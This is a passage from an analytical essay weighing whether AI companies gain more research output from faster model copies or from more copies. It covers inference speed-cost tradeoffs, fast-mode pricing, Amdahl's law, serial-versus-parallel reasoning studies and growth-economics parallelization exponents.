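Special chips are also less flexible than GPUs, the general-purpose chips that Nvidia sells. A company can move GPU capacity between fast and slow service in software, hour by hour, but with special chips it fixes the ratio when it orders them, and Shan and colleagues say that changing it takes months of physical work. GPUs can also train models, whereas Thompson considers the links between Cerebras chips too weak to make them attractive for training. An AI company that bought such chips for its automated researchers couldn't easily use them for experiments later.

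A company can also get speed from a smaller model. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller coding model that produced more than 1,000 tokens per second, according to SummarizeMeeting's *Codex Spark*. The exponent γ doesn't apply here, because a smaller model is both faster and cheaper per token, but the user gives up quality. OpenAI says that until Ultrafast, real-time speed typically meant choosing a smaller or more specialized model.

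### What companies charge

Several AI companies now sell the same model at more than one speed. Anthropic introduced a fast mode for its Claude Opus 4.6 model that was 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* lists output prices of $25 per million tokens in standard mode and $150 in fast mode. The speed and price ratios give a γ of about 2.0.

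With Opus 4.8, Anthropic cut the fast price to $50, twice the standard rate, and γ fell to 0.76. It kept these terms for Opus 5, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also lists a doubled price for the company's most capable generally available model, which costs $40 per million output tokens at standard speed and $80 for up to 2.5 times the speed.

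OpenAI's terms are almost identical. OpenAI's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the speed and charges twice the standard rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. The price multiple is the same for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 and $80, the same prices as Fable 5.2. OpenAI also has a faster tier, Ultrafast. For GPT-6 Astra, it costs six times the standard rate and is up to eight times as fast, on ordinary Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Harris (2026) in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*. Six times the price for eight times the speed gives a γ of 0.86.

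The last column below shows how many faster copies a company could run on the chips that run 1,000 copies at the slower speed. The figures in the price rows assume costs rise in proportion to prices.

| Comparison | Speed | Cost or price per token | γ | Copies left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B on Google chips, 2022 (measured) | 3.3× | 2.4× | 0.7 | 125 |
| InferenceX configuration, 2026 (measured) | 10.4× | 29.5× | 1.4 | 3 |
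| Opus 4.6 fast mode (price) | 2.5× | 6× | 2.0 | 67 |
| Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fast modes (price) | 2.5× | 2× | 0.76 | 200 |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast (price) | 8× | 6× | 0.86 | 21 |

The advertised speeds are maximums, so buyers may face higher exponents than these. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* guarantees more than 80 tokens per second 99% of the time. If the standard speed is about 54, a customer who got only the guaranteed speed would pay double for about 1.5 times the speed, which is a γ of about 1.7.

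Prices are also an imperfect guide to costs. In June 2026, Anthropic was selling fast mode at six times the standard price for Opus 4.7 and twice the standard price for Opus 4.8, although both models had the same standard price and advertised speedup. It seems unlikely that the real cost of speed fell by two thirds from one version to the next. OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for Ultrafast on its GPT-6.2 models until the end of February 2027, and will charge six times from March 1. If those models also run up to eight times as fast in that mode, their γ will rise from 0.53 to 0.86 on March 1 with no change in the hardware.

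The error could go in either direction. Suppose a company spends $10 to produce a million tokens that it sells for $40. If it sells fast tokens at $80, it could spend eight times as much producing them and still break even, so the true γ could be as high as 2.3. But Shan and colleagues think fast modes may earn better margins than standard service, in which case costs rise less than prices.

With the InferenceX exponent of 1.4, copies running 2.5 times as fast would cost 3.6 times as much per token, and copies running eight times as fast would cost about 18 times as much. OpenAI and Anthropic charge far less than that. The gap may come partly from lower profits on the fast modes and partly from starting at a moderate speed, where the frontier is flatter. The companies may also have better software than the public benchmark uses. Harris quotes OpenAI's inference lead, Philippe Tillet, as saying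 that Astra can write high-performance programs for Nvidia's chips. Neither company publishes its costs, but for speedups between about two and ten times, a γ between 0.7 and 1.4 seems a reasonable guess, with higher values for larger speedups.

### Who pays for speed

Besides the cost, a company has to know what the extra speed is worth. In his paper on inference economics, Erdil inferred that a token's value rises with about the third power of its speed, although some of his tables use an exponent of 4. With an exponent of 3, a token that arrives twice as fast is worth eight times as much. A seller short of chips would then earn more by speeding up its copies as long as γ stayed below 3, because the gain in value per token would outweigh the loss in volume.

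Prices in 2026 suggest that many buyers value speed much less than that. With an exponent of 3, tokens at 2.5 times the speed would be worth almost 16 times as much, so nearly everyone should want fast mode at twice the price. Yet OpenAI has customers for service even slower than standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists batch jobs at half the standard rate. On GPT-6.2 Astra, background requests cost 30% less than standard if they can wait up to two hours and 40% less if they can wait up to eight. Output from GPT-6 Astra ranges from $25 per million tokens for a batch job to $300 for Ultrafast. Erdil's exponent may still be right for some buyers, but an average across such different customers isn't very informative about any one of them.

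Many people who pay for speed are waiting at a screen for an answer. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and quick rounds of code changes, and standard mode for long autonomous tasks. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* advises against running large asynchronous jobs in fast mode, partly because they can increase traffic too quickly and partly because they often don't need the speed. Fast mode can save a person's paid time, which is expensive compared with tokens, but it saves no wages when an AI agent works alone. If a programmer who earns $100 an hour saves six minutes by using fast mode, the time is worth $10, enough to cover the extra cost of 250,000 output tokens from Fable 5.2.

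Thompson makes a broader version of this argument. He separates "answer inference", in which a person waits for a reply, from "agentic inference", in which a machine carries out a task. He thinks speed matters most for answers and memory matters most for tasks, because agents need to keep track of their context, state and history. Delays don't matter when an agent runs a job overnight, so he expects companies to run such agents on slower, cheaper memory and less advanced chips. He considers the present demand for fast coding models temporary, because it depends on people defining and checking the work. He expects agentic inference to become by far the larger market, since the number of people doesn't limit it.

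Thompson's argument is convincing for jobs that nobody needs before morning. It is weaker for research at an AI company, where people may be waiting for the result even if nobody is watching the agent. If an agent takes three weeks to do what a faster one could do in one, the company gets its next model later, and its competitors may build theirs first. Thompson discusses how long a user waits for a reply, not how much a company would pay to finish a research project sooner.

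OpenAI offers some direct evidence from research, although it is advertising its own product. It says that its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results the next morning. With Ultrafast, it sees them fitting several rounds into a working day. But people still read the results and choose the next experiment, so this is closer to Thompson's answer inference than to unattended research. A faster model also can't shorten the experiments, except where the model's own work was part of what took all night. Market prices are therefore weak evidence of what speed is worth to an automated researcher, and a forecaster has to work that out from the structure of the research.

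Companies have rapidly growing capacity to divide between copies and speed. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, largely because newer chips are better at it. Counting all the chips sold to date, Epoch AI put that growth at 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and it expects the pace to slow. A company whose own capacity grew 4.6-fold could run 4.6 times as many copies at the same speed or, at a γ of 1.4, the same number of copies about 1.9 times as fast.

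## Work that cannot be divided

Whether extra speed is worth its price to a company depends on how much of its research must be done in sequence. Copies can work on some steps in parallel, but a step that uses the result of an earlier one has to wait for it, no matter how many copies are free.

### Work and span

Computer scientists describe a job of this kind with two numbers. The work, W, is the time that all the steps together would take a single worker. The span, D, is the time taken by the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. For a research project, the span is its serial depth. With p workers,

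time ≥ max( W/p , D )

because p workers can do at most p steps at once, and nobody can start a step before its inputs exist. A sensibly organized team gets close to this bound. If no worker sits idle while a step is ready to start, the job takes at most W/p + D, which is never more than twice the bound.

*A Separation Logic for Parallel Time Complexity with Work and Span Credits* (2026) sets out a method for proving how long parallel programs take. It includes a small program with a work (total number of steps) of 8k + 1 and a span (longest chain of steps that must run in order) of 5k + 1. When k is 100, the work is 801 steps and the span is 501. The program therefore takes at least 501 steps on any number of processors, and never runs more than about 1.6 times as fast as it would on one.

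If every copy runs s times as fast, the bound becomes

time ≥ max( W/(ps) , D/s )

Extra copies reduce only W/p, the total work divided by the number of copies. They help until W/p falls to D, the length of the longest chain of steps that must be done in order, and after that they do nothing. Faster copies reduce both W/p and D because they shorten every thinking step, including those in the longest chain, but they can't shorten the wait for a training run.

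### Amdahl's law

The best-known version of this argument comes from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made it in 1967. Suppose a fraction f of a job has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly. If one worker needs one unit of time, p workers need f for the sequential part and (1 − f)/p for the rest, so

speedup = 1 / ( f + (1 − f)/p )

As p grows, the second term in the denominator vanishes and the speedup approaches 1/f.

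If a project would take one copy 100 days, 10 of them strictly sequential, ten copies finish it in 10 + 90/10 = 19 days, 5.3 times as fast. A hundred copies take 10.9 days, and a million still take slightly more than 10. One copy running at ten times the speed takes exactly 10 days.

In 1988 John Gustafson objected that people who get more processors usually take on a bigger job rather than finish the same one sooner. If the hundred copies worked for the full 100 days, spending 10 on the sequential part and 90 on work they could divide, they would do work that would take one copy 9,010 days. For a research company, that means testing about ninety times as many ideas in the same period. This is a gain if there are that many ideas worth testing, but no single long line of inquiry ends any sooner.

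### A research tree, worked twice

A hypothetical project starts with one day of planning, splits into separate leads, and ends with one day of comparing the results. Within each lead, every day's work depends on the previous day's. The wide version has 100 leads of 10 days each, and the deep version has 4 leads of 250 days each. Both contain 1,002 days of work, but the wide version has a span of 12 days and the deep version 252.

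| | Wide: 100 leads of 10 days | Deep: 4 leads of 250 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 copies at ordinary speed | 102 days | 252 days |
| 100 copies at ordinary speed | 12 days | 252 days |
| 10 copies at ten times the speed | 10.2 days | 25.2 days |

On the wide project, ten times the copies and ten times the speed are almost equally good. On the deep project, six of the original ten copies are already idle, and ninety more would be idle too. The wide project also has a limit on how many copies it can use, though a higher one. A thousand copies would still take 12 days to finish it, while ten copies at a hundred times the speed would take about one day.

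The comparison is too favorable to speed in one respect, because ten copies at ten times the speed produce as many tokens as a hundred ordinary copies but need more chips whenever the speed-cost exponent γ is above 0.

The comparison also understates the advantage of speed because it fixes the leads in advance. On the wide project, the fast copies finish their first ten leads after about a day, and they could drop or redirect the other ninety based on the results. A hundred slow copies start every lead at once and finish them all on the same day, so the result of one lead can't change how they pursue another.

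### Problems that may have no shortcut

The span is treated as fixed in these examples, but a job can sometimes be reorganized to shorten its longest chain of steps. One worker needs about a million steps to add up a million numbers. Enough workers could add the numbers in pairs, then add the totals in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds. Complexity theorists study which problems can be reorganized this way. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) applies results from that field to machine learning. Its hypothesis is that progress in reasoning, decision-making and modeling systems that change over time requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation.

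The definition relies on a class of problems called TC. A problem belongs to TC if it can be solved by a circuit of simple logic gates in which the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, and the longest chain of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of log n. For an input of a million items, the base-2 logarithm is about 20 and its square about 400, so the chain can be very short compared with the input. Liu and colleagues call problems in TC parallel and all others inherently serial. The limit on the number of gates is essential because a circuit of exponential size could often solve a problem with a short chain, but it would be too large to build.

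In a plain-language companion to the paper, Liu and colleagues use the example of balls bouncing in a box. With one ball, a formula gives its position after ten seconds without tracking each bounce. With five balls, each collision depends on where the earlier ones sent the balls, so a simulation has to work through them in order. Another example is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends on its own color and those of its two neighbors. The rule has only eight cases, but in general the only known way to find the row's state after many updates is to carry out every update.

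The hypothesis goes well beyond what anyone has proved. It assumes that some problems in P, the class of problems that computers can solve in a reasonable time, lie outside TC. Nearly all complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it. If it's true, Rule 110 is inherently serial, because earlier work showed that it is among the problems in P that are hardest to parallelize. Liu and colleagues also construct decision problems and prove that carrying out even an approximately optimal strategy for them is inherently serial. They prove a second theorem about diffusion models, which produce an output by removing noise from it over many steps. Under certain conditions, even infinitely many steps don't let these models solve problems that a circuit of constant depth can't.

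For mathematical reasoning, the argument rests only on a resemblance. A grade-school word problem looks like a network of quantities, each calculated from others, and evaluating such networks in general is one of the hardest problems in P to parallelize. The companion page lists hard mathematical reasoning as a proven case, but the paper lists it under the hypothesis.

Liu and colleagues also point out that these results concern the general case. Most instances that come up in practice may be easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough. The companion page gives the example of a room, where predicting the position of every particle in ten seconds is serial but predicting the temperature is not. Researchers often make progress by finding an easier question like this. The theorems also don't apply directly to a research program, because it has no input size n.

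The theory is more informative about the models that would do the research. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so the computation behind any one token has a fixed depth. A copy can carry out a longer chain of dependent steps only by writing tokens one after another. A 96-layer model that writes 32,768 tokens goes through about 3.1 million layers in sequence. If 32 copies write 1,024 tokens each, they produce the same number of tokens, but each copy goes through only about 98,000 layers.

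### When short attempts add up to nothing

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, study a puzzle for which that difference is decisive. The model receives a jumbled list of links that form two separate paths, along with a starting point and two possible destinations, and must work out which destination the start connects to. They assume a model can look up the neighbors of only one point at a time. If each path has L links, L − 1 lookups always solve the puzzle, but a model that makes at most (L − 2)/2 lookups is right exactly half the time. With paths of 100 links, a copy limited to 49 lookups therefore does no better than chance, and neither would a vote among a million such copies.

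A harder version of the puzzle has a series of junctions where the model can take a wrong turn. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small models on it from scratch. With five junctions, a model trained to write out a full search, including dead ends, found a valid route every time, while a model trained to write only the shortest route never did. On these puzzles, short chains succeeded about as often as random turns would, which is one time in 3 × 4^(d−1) for d junctions. With five junctions that is one in 768, so a company would need about 530 short chains for a 50% chance that at least one was right. Each additional junction would multiply that number by four.

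Three open models with about 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on a version of the puzzle. They needed a single chain of roughly a thousand tokens to beat chance, and with shorter chains, extra attempts hardly helped. Once the chains were long enough, lengthening them further helped less and less, and Mirtaheri and colleagues conclude that extra attempts then become the better use of tokens.

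### One long chain or many short ones

Several groups have run similar comparisons on ordinary benchmarks, giving one model the same number of tokens either for a single long line of reasoning or for many independent attempts. Unlike agents on a shared project, the copies in these tests don't cooperate. A program picks the final answer, usually by majority vote.

When token budgets are small, one long chain of reasoning usually does better than a vote among several shorter ones. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, found that voting was almost always worse than a longer chain at the same total number of tokens, although it improved on a single short attempt, in some cases by more than 10%. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) compared repeated revision of an answer with a vote among independent attempts, using five models and three benchmarks. Revision did better in 43 of 45 configurations. The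 largest gap was on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics questions, where six rounds of revision answered 23 correctly (76.7%) and six independent attempts answered 9 (30.0%). The budgets were small, however. The paper reports 13.8 points of accuracy per thousand tokens for the six-round version, which implies an average of at most about 7,000 tokens per question.

A long chain of reasoning has an even clearer advantage when a task requires many steps in order. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 models on long procedures. The models either reasoned before each answer or used the same number of tokens to produce immediate answers and vote on them. Voting improved results only marginally, far less than reasoning did.

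With larger token budgets, parallel attempts often do better than a single long chain. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that with 16,000 tokens per question, parallel attempts were 22% more accurate than one chain that the researchers kept prompting to continue, and 47% more accurate than one chain forced to a set length. In *ParaThinker* (2025), a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped improving on AIME 2024 once its single chain passed 32,000 tokens, while versions that split the budget over two, four or eight paths kept improving. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) suggests one reason. Many of the chains that ran past their limit had fallen into loops, and many models wrote better programs when researchers cut off the reasoning early and made them answer, with one model gaining almost 20 percentage points.

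These results conflict less than they seem to. A chain of reasoning is worth extending as long as the model is still making progress, and how long that lasts depends on the model and the task. Dividing the budget into chains shorter than this cuts off useful reasoning, but once the model stops making progress, a fresh attempt is more useful than continuing.

Starting afresh has a further advantage. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent solutions with a series in which the model could see its earlier answers. Independent solutions did better on AIME 2025 and on 167 programming problems, and the paper looked for the cause by elimination. Choosing among the solutions in a series in the same way as among independent ones narrowed the gap in programming but didn't close it. Longer inputs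 didn't explain the gap either, since putting 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of each problem left accuracy about the same, at about 63% against 62%.

The main cause seems to have been that models stopped exploring once they had seen an answer. By the eighth solution in a series, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was thinking for fewer than 2,000 tokens on average, and the models sometimes repeated a wrong answer almost word for word. Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions but not the number of tokens, so the series also used less computation. Their result is therefore better evidence about how these models handle their own earlier answers than about sequential thought in general.

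### How far parallel attempts go

Majority voting makes a model more likely to settle on the answer it already favors. Suppose each attempt gives either the right answer or the same wrong one, and is right 60% of the time. A vote of 11 attempts is right about 75% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 98%. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, adding copies makes the result worse, and the same votes are right about 25% and 2% of the time.

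Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, found both kinds of question in real benchmarks, and many questions on which the number of attempts made no difference. They tested four models on seven sets of questions with up to 128 attempts per question, and chose among the answers by voting, with a scoring model, or with a perfect judge. For each of the 84 combinations, they compared the number of attempts that gave the best overall accuracy with the smallest number each question needed to reach its own best accuracy. The average question needed fewer attempts than the overall number in 79 combinations, and less than half as many in 78. When Qwen3-4B answered a set of 500 mathematics problems and the answers were chosen by voting, the average question needed only 6% of the overall number. A few questions that improve slowly with more attempts raise the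 number used for all the others.

That finding shows that tokens were wasted, but it doesn't show that a longer chain would have used them better. Wang and colleagues also reduced the waste by training a small predictor to estimate, before the model starts, how many attempts a question needs. This cut running time and memory use by more than half and changed accuracy by less than two points.

Another remedy is to let a copy read all the attempts and think about them. *HeavySkill* (2026) reports a test on 10,000 questions in which a model made 16 attempts at each and then reasoned over the results. This beat voting and often recovered the right answer when fewer than half of the attempts had found it. The extra step has to wait for the attempts to finish, so it adds to the span.

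The most relevant comparison for research agents covers stronger models and much larger budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. They measured how much a single run gained from a budget far above the usual one, and whether the same total budget worked better in one long run or split across up to ten shorter ones.

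| Benchmark | Usual budget and largest tested, in tokens | Gain from the larger budget, in points | Where splitting the budget wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | At small budgets already |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | At small budgets already |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | Only near the largest budget |
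| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | Only near the largest budget |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | Only near the largest budget |

The two benchmarks where splitting helps early consist of questions that a model answers without tools. In the other three, the model works in an environment that keeps its files and earlier results, and a new attempt has to rebuild all of that. AI research is much more like the second group. The scoring also favored splitting, because a set of attempts counted as a success if any one of them was right. A company gets that benefit only when it can recognize the right answer, which is easy for a program that has to pass tests and much harder for a new idea about how to train a model.

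Newer models also seem to make better use of a long run. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while most of the later ones were still improving at larger budgets. This part of the test had only 12 problems, so the evidence is weak. But if the pattern holds, the budget at which splitting beats a single run will grow as models improve, and a single copy will have longer chains of useful work to do.

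### Equal tokens, unequal time

Comparing one long chain with parallel copies at equal token counts leaves out how long each takes. Sixteen copies that split a token budget equally finish in a sixteenth of the time one copy would need, so a long chain that is only slightly more accurate may not be worth the wait. The long chain also uses more chip time per token because its context keeps growing.

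*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared serial and parallel methods on 456 hard programming problems. At every token budget, repeatedly checking and revising one solution beat generating many solutions in parallel. At 160,000 tokens, revision solved about 49% of the problems and parallel generation about 45%, though the parallel method was quicker. The best system combined the two, running 16 independent threads that each went through up to 16 rounds of checking and revision. It used 7.6 million tokens per problem and did as well as the underlying model would have if a perfect judge had picked the best of 16 attempts. Revision probably worked better here than in the experiments by Gu and colleagues because Zhang's team had trained the model to find faults in its own solutions, so each round gave it something new to respond to.

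At 54 tokens per second, roughly the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, one copy would take about 49 minutes to write 160,000 tokens. Sixteen copies sharing the budget would take about three minutes. On Cerebras chips, which run the model at 750 tokens per second, one copy would take less than four minutes. The company could then get the extra four points of accuracy with almost no extra delay, if it were willing to pay the higher price per token.

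## When a faster copy is worth more than extra copies

A company that speeds up its AI researchers has to run fewer of them, so it needs to know how much research it loses when the workforce shrinks. Growth economists describe this with the parallelization exponent λ. Multiplying the number of workers by n multiplies research output by n^λ. If λ is 1, a hundred times as many workers do a hundred times as much research. At 0.7 they do about 25 times as much, and at 0.4 only about six times.

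### A parameter from growth economics

The exponent comes from work by the economist Charles Jones. Earlier models implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster, and Jones (1995) argued that the record of industrialized economies contradicted them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the central equation of Jones's alternative as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

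Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ sets how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, represents the "stepping-on-toes effect", in which people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β, which is above 0, represents the "fishing-out effect", in which people find the easy ideas first and later ones take more effort.

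Duplicated work is less useful in research than in manufacturing. A second factory that makes the same car doubles the number of cars. But Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that when two research teams do the same work, the repeated work is mostly worthless.

### Why λ is hard to measure

Both effects slow progress down, and historical data rarely show which one was responsible. Dividing both sides of Jones's equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ L^λ A^(−β). If technology and the research workforce both grow at steady rates, this expression stays constant only when

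λ × (growth rate of L) = β × (growth rate of A)

The data therefore fix the ratio of λ to β but neither exponent on its own.

In the US data that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) analyze in *Estimating Idea Production*, productivity grew by about 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 and research effort by about 5.15%, a ratio of 0.27. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.7 fits those figures, and so does a λ of 0.4 with a β of 1.5, because λ/β is about 0.27 in both cases. Sources that use different values of λ and β often have similar ratios. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues assumed a λ of 1 and estimated β at 3.1, a ratio of 0.32, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 and 2.4, a ratio of 0.31.

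Estimating the exponents separately requires periods in which technology and research effort moved apart, and the American data contain hardly any. Because the correlation between the two series is 0.974, Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of observations provide about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would. Their best fit put λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, so λ could easily be 0.4 or 1. They couldn't rule out zero, which would mean that research effort made no difference.

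They had more success with Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers keep detailed records. Its efficiency and the effort behind it did not rise in step, which made the two exponents easier to estimate separately, and λ came out at 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08. They call even this evidence weaker than they would like, partly because developers may put in more effort when progress looks likely. For four other areas of software, they had only a single figure for the rate of progress in each, and the estimates were very imprecise. In computer vision, the 90% interval for λ ran from 0.29 to 6.0.

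### Where 0.4 comes from

Ryan Greenblatt's post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical AI company with 50 times as many researchers as a normal one, each working 50 times as fast. In the discussion under the post, Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with a reader that parallelization penalties might be severe, and worked through an example with a λ of 0.4. Since 50^0.4 is about 4.8, fifty times as many workers would be worth only about as much as making the original workers five times as fast. The fiftyfold increase in speed would be worth about ten times as much as the fiftyfold increase in numbers.

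Greenblatt described 0.4 as about the harshest penalty he had heard of, and said he believed it came from studies of software engineering. He didn't name the studies, so the figure can't be traced to a measurement of programming teams. It is close to the Stockfish estimate of 0.39, but only that resemblance connects them. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort on Stockfish by the number of tests the project ran each day, which is closer to a count of experiments than a count of programmers. Greenblatt chose 0.4 as a pessimistic assumption to show that speed would keep its advantage even then.

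### Whether λ applies to speed

Greenblatt applied the penalty to the number of workers but not to their speed. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, in which λ is 0.7 by default, has no such distinction, and readers argued about this in the comments on Trent Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*.

Kannegieter thought a λ of 0.7 was too high for AI research. He argued that rival companies and governments chase the same prizes and that a boom attracts investors who can't judge what they are funding. He calculated that lowering λ to 0.1 would delay full automation from 2040 to 2045 on Davidson's best-guess settings. A commenter who tried other settings got a delay of two or three years, and pointed out that many fields have secretive rivals and ignorant investors.

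A further comment raised a more basic problem. If an AI system takes over coding, which makes up half of the research cycle, the same researchers can work twice as fast. The number of people working in parallel hasn't changed, so a penalty for parallel work shouldn't apply. But Davidson's model raised the whole output of research to the power λ before adding it to the running total. The doubled speed would therefore count as only 1.6 times as much progress with λ at 0.7, and 1.07 times as much with Kannegieter's 0.1.

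Kannegieter answered a similar point from a reader who suggested giving every researcher a brilliant assistant. He said that researchers at different companies would still pursue the same goals, so the assistants might speed up progress without changing the penalty. He thereby concedes most of the objection, because if the amount of duplication stays the same, researchers who work twice as fast should get twice as much done, duplicates included. Duplication between companies also has little bearing on how one company should divide its chips, because it happens either way.

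Davidson thought a low λ, which means a harsh penalty on parallel work, would make the arrival of human-level AI more dramatic. A company with such AI could get around the penalty by running fewer copies much faster. If one copy running ten times as fast used no more compute than ten copies at normal speed, replacing every ten copies with one fast copy would multiply research output by 10^(1−λ). That is about 2 if λ is 0.7, and about 8 if it is 0.1.

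Jones's equation gives progress per unit of time, which is a good reason to treat speed separately from the number of researchers. If every researcher, test run and meeting went twice as fast, the same events would happen in half the time, and dA/dt would double with L unchanged. Researchers would duplicate no more of each other's work than before. Progress therefore rises in proportion to speed, as long as everything in the research process speeds up together. We can't test this with growth data, because human researchers have always thought at roughly the same speed.

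Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model of an intelligence explosion relied on the same reasoning. As Ord describes the model, AI researchers keep doubling computer speeds, and each doubling also doubles their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes six months, so the researchers become infinitely fast by the end of the fourth year. Ord calls the model instructive but impractical. Faster chips have needed more and more labor and money, and each new generation takes time to make.

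Recent models often use a single quantity for research labor and don't represent speed separately. Ord notes that they usually define AI labor as computing power multiplied by the AI's efficiency. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts the copies that a company's chips can run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also converts better AI models into extra researchers, one for one, and calls that assumption potentially questionable. In Greenblatt's example, this choice changes the result about tenfold. If a λ of 0.4 applies only to the number of copies, his imagined company has 50 × 4.8, or about 240 times the labor of a normal one. If λ applies to the combined 2,500-fold increase in speed and numbers, the company has only about 23 times as much.

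It isn't clear that AI copies would have the same λ as people. Davidson expected theirs to be higher. When spending on a field rises, salaries rise too, so the money buys less research than it seems to, and the field has to hire weaker researchers. Both effects look like a parallelization penalty in the data, and neither applies to copies of a model. A commenter on Kannegieter's review added that copies can share what they learn almost instantly, which makes them more like one giant researcher than a crowd. But Greenblatt warns that copies of one model may think too much alike to find the best ideas, although he assumes for his example that the company has solved this problem.

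### The break-even condition

Extra speed is worth more than extra copies when λ is low enough relative to the cost of speed. The calculation below is this reference's own. It combines λ with the speed-cost exponent γ and measures effective research labor, E, as the number of copies raised to the power λ, times their speed.

If a company with a fixed fleet of chips makes every copy s times as fast, the number of copies falls to

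n = 1 / s^(1+γ)

of what it was. Compared with the slower fleet, research labor is

E = n^λ × s = s^(1 − λ(1+γ))

Running faster pays if this exponent is positive, which means

λ < 1 / (1+γ)

If running copies faster doesn't reduce the total number of tokens, γ is 0 and the threshold is 1, so faster copies are worth more than extra copies whenever there is any penalty on adding copies. The threshold falls as the loss of tokens from running faster grows. If λ applied to speed as well, labor would depend only on the total number of tokens, and running faster would never help once it reduced that total.

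The same threshold applies when a growing company decides how to use new chips. With k times the computing capacity, it can run k times as many copies, which multiplies its labor by k^λ, or run the same number of copies k^(1/(1+γ)) times as fast, which multiplies its labor by the same factor as the speed. With 4.6 times the capacity and a γ of 1.4, faster copies would multiply its labor by 1.9. Extra copies would multiply it by 1.8 if λ is 0.4 and by 2.9 if λ is 0.7.

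Copies in the InferenceX configuration run 10.4 times as fast, but the company can run only about 1/307 as many.

- If λ is 0.3, having 307 times fewer copies divides labor by 307^0.3, or about 5.6. The speed multiplies it by 10.4, so the company ends up with about 1.9 times as much labor.
- If λ is 0.4, the loss of copies divides labor by 9.9, and the company has about 1.05 times as much.
- If λ is 0.7, the loss of copies divides labor by 55, and the company has about 0.19 times as much.

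A company would get about the same research labor from 307,000 slow copies as from 1,000 fast ones if λ were 0.4, but the fast copies would provide only a fifth as much if λ were 0.7.

The table repeats the calculation for other prices of speed, using unrounded values of γ. The three price-based rows assume that costs rise in proportion to prices. The last three columns give research labor as a multiple of what the slower fleet would do.

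| Comparison | γ | Speed pays if λ is below | Labor if λ = 0.3 | Labor if λ = 0.4 | Labor if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast modes at twice the price, 2.5× speed | 0.76 | 0.57 | 1.5× | 1.3× | 0.81× |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, 8× speed | 0.86 | 0.54 | 2.5× | 1.7× | 0.53× |
| InferenceX configuration, 10.4× speed | 1.4 | 0.41 | 1.9× | 1.05× | 0.19× |
| Opus 4.6 fast mode, 2.5× speed | 2.0 | 0.34 | 1.1× | 0.85× | 0.38× |

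At Davidson's default λ of 0.7, none of these speedups is worth giving up the extra copies. Even Steinhardt's optimistic rule, with a γ of 0.5, gives a threshold of only 0.67. At a λ of 0.3, all four speedups are worth it. Most of the thresholds fall between 0.4 and 0.7, the range of values that people in this debate have used for λ, so the choice between speed and copies depends heavily on which value is right.

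Greenblatt's example also depends on γ. He assumes that ten H100 chips could run one AI researcher at 50 times human speed, or that a fifth of a chip could run one at human speed. The same ten chips would therefore run 50 slow copies, which makes γ zero, and he says he is ignoring the efficiency gained by running slower. At a λ of 0.4, the fast copy is worth about ten times as much as the 50 slow ones. But if γ were 0.76, the chips could run nearly a thousand slow copies, and the fast one would be worth only about three times as much as all of them. Even three times is probably too high, because γ tends to rise with speed and a fiftyfold speedup covers a very long stretch of the frontier.

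### What the condition leaves out

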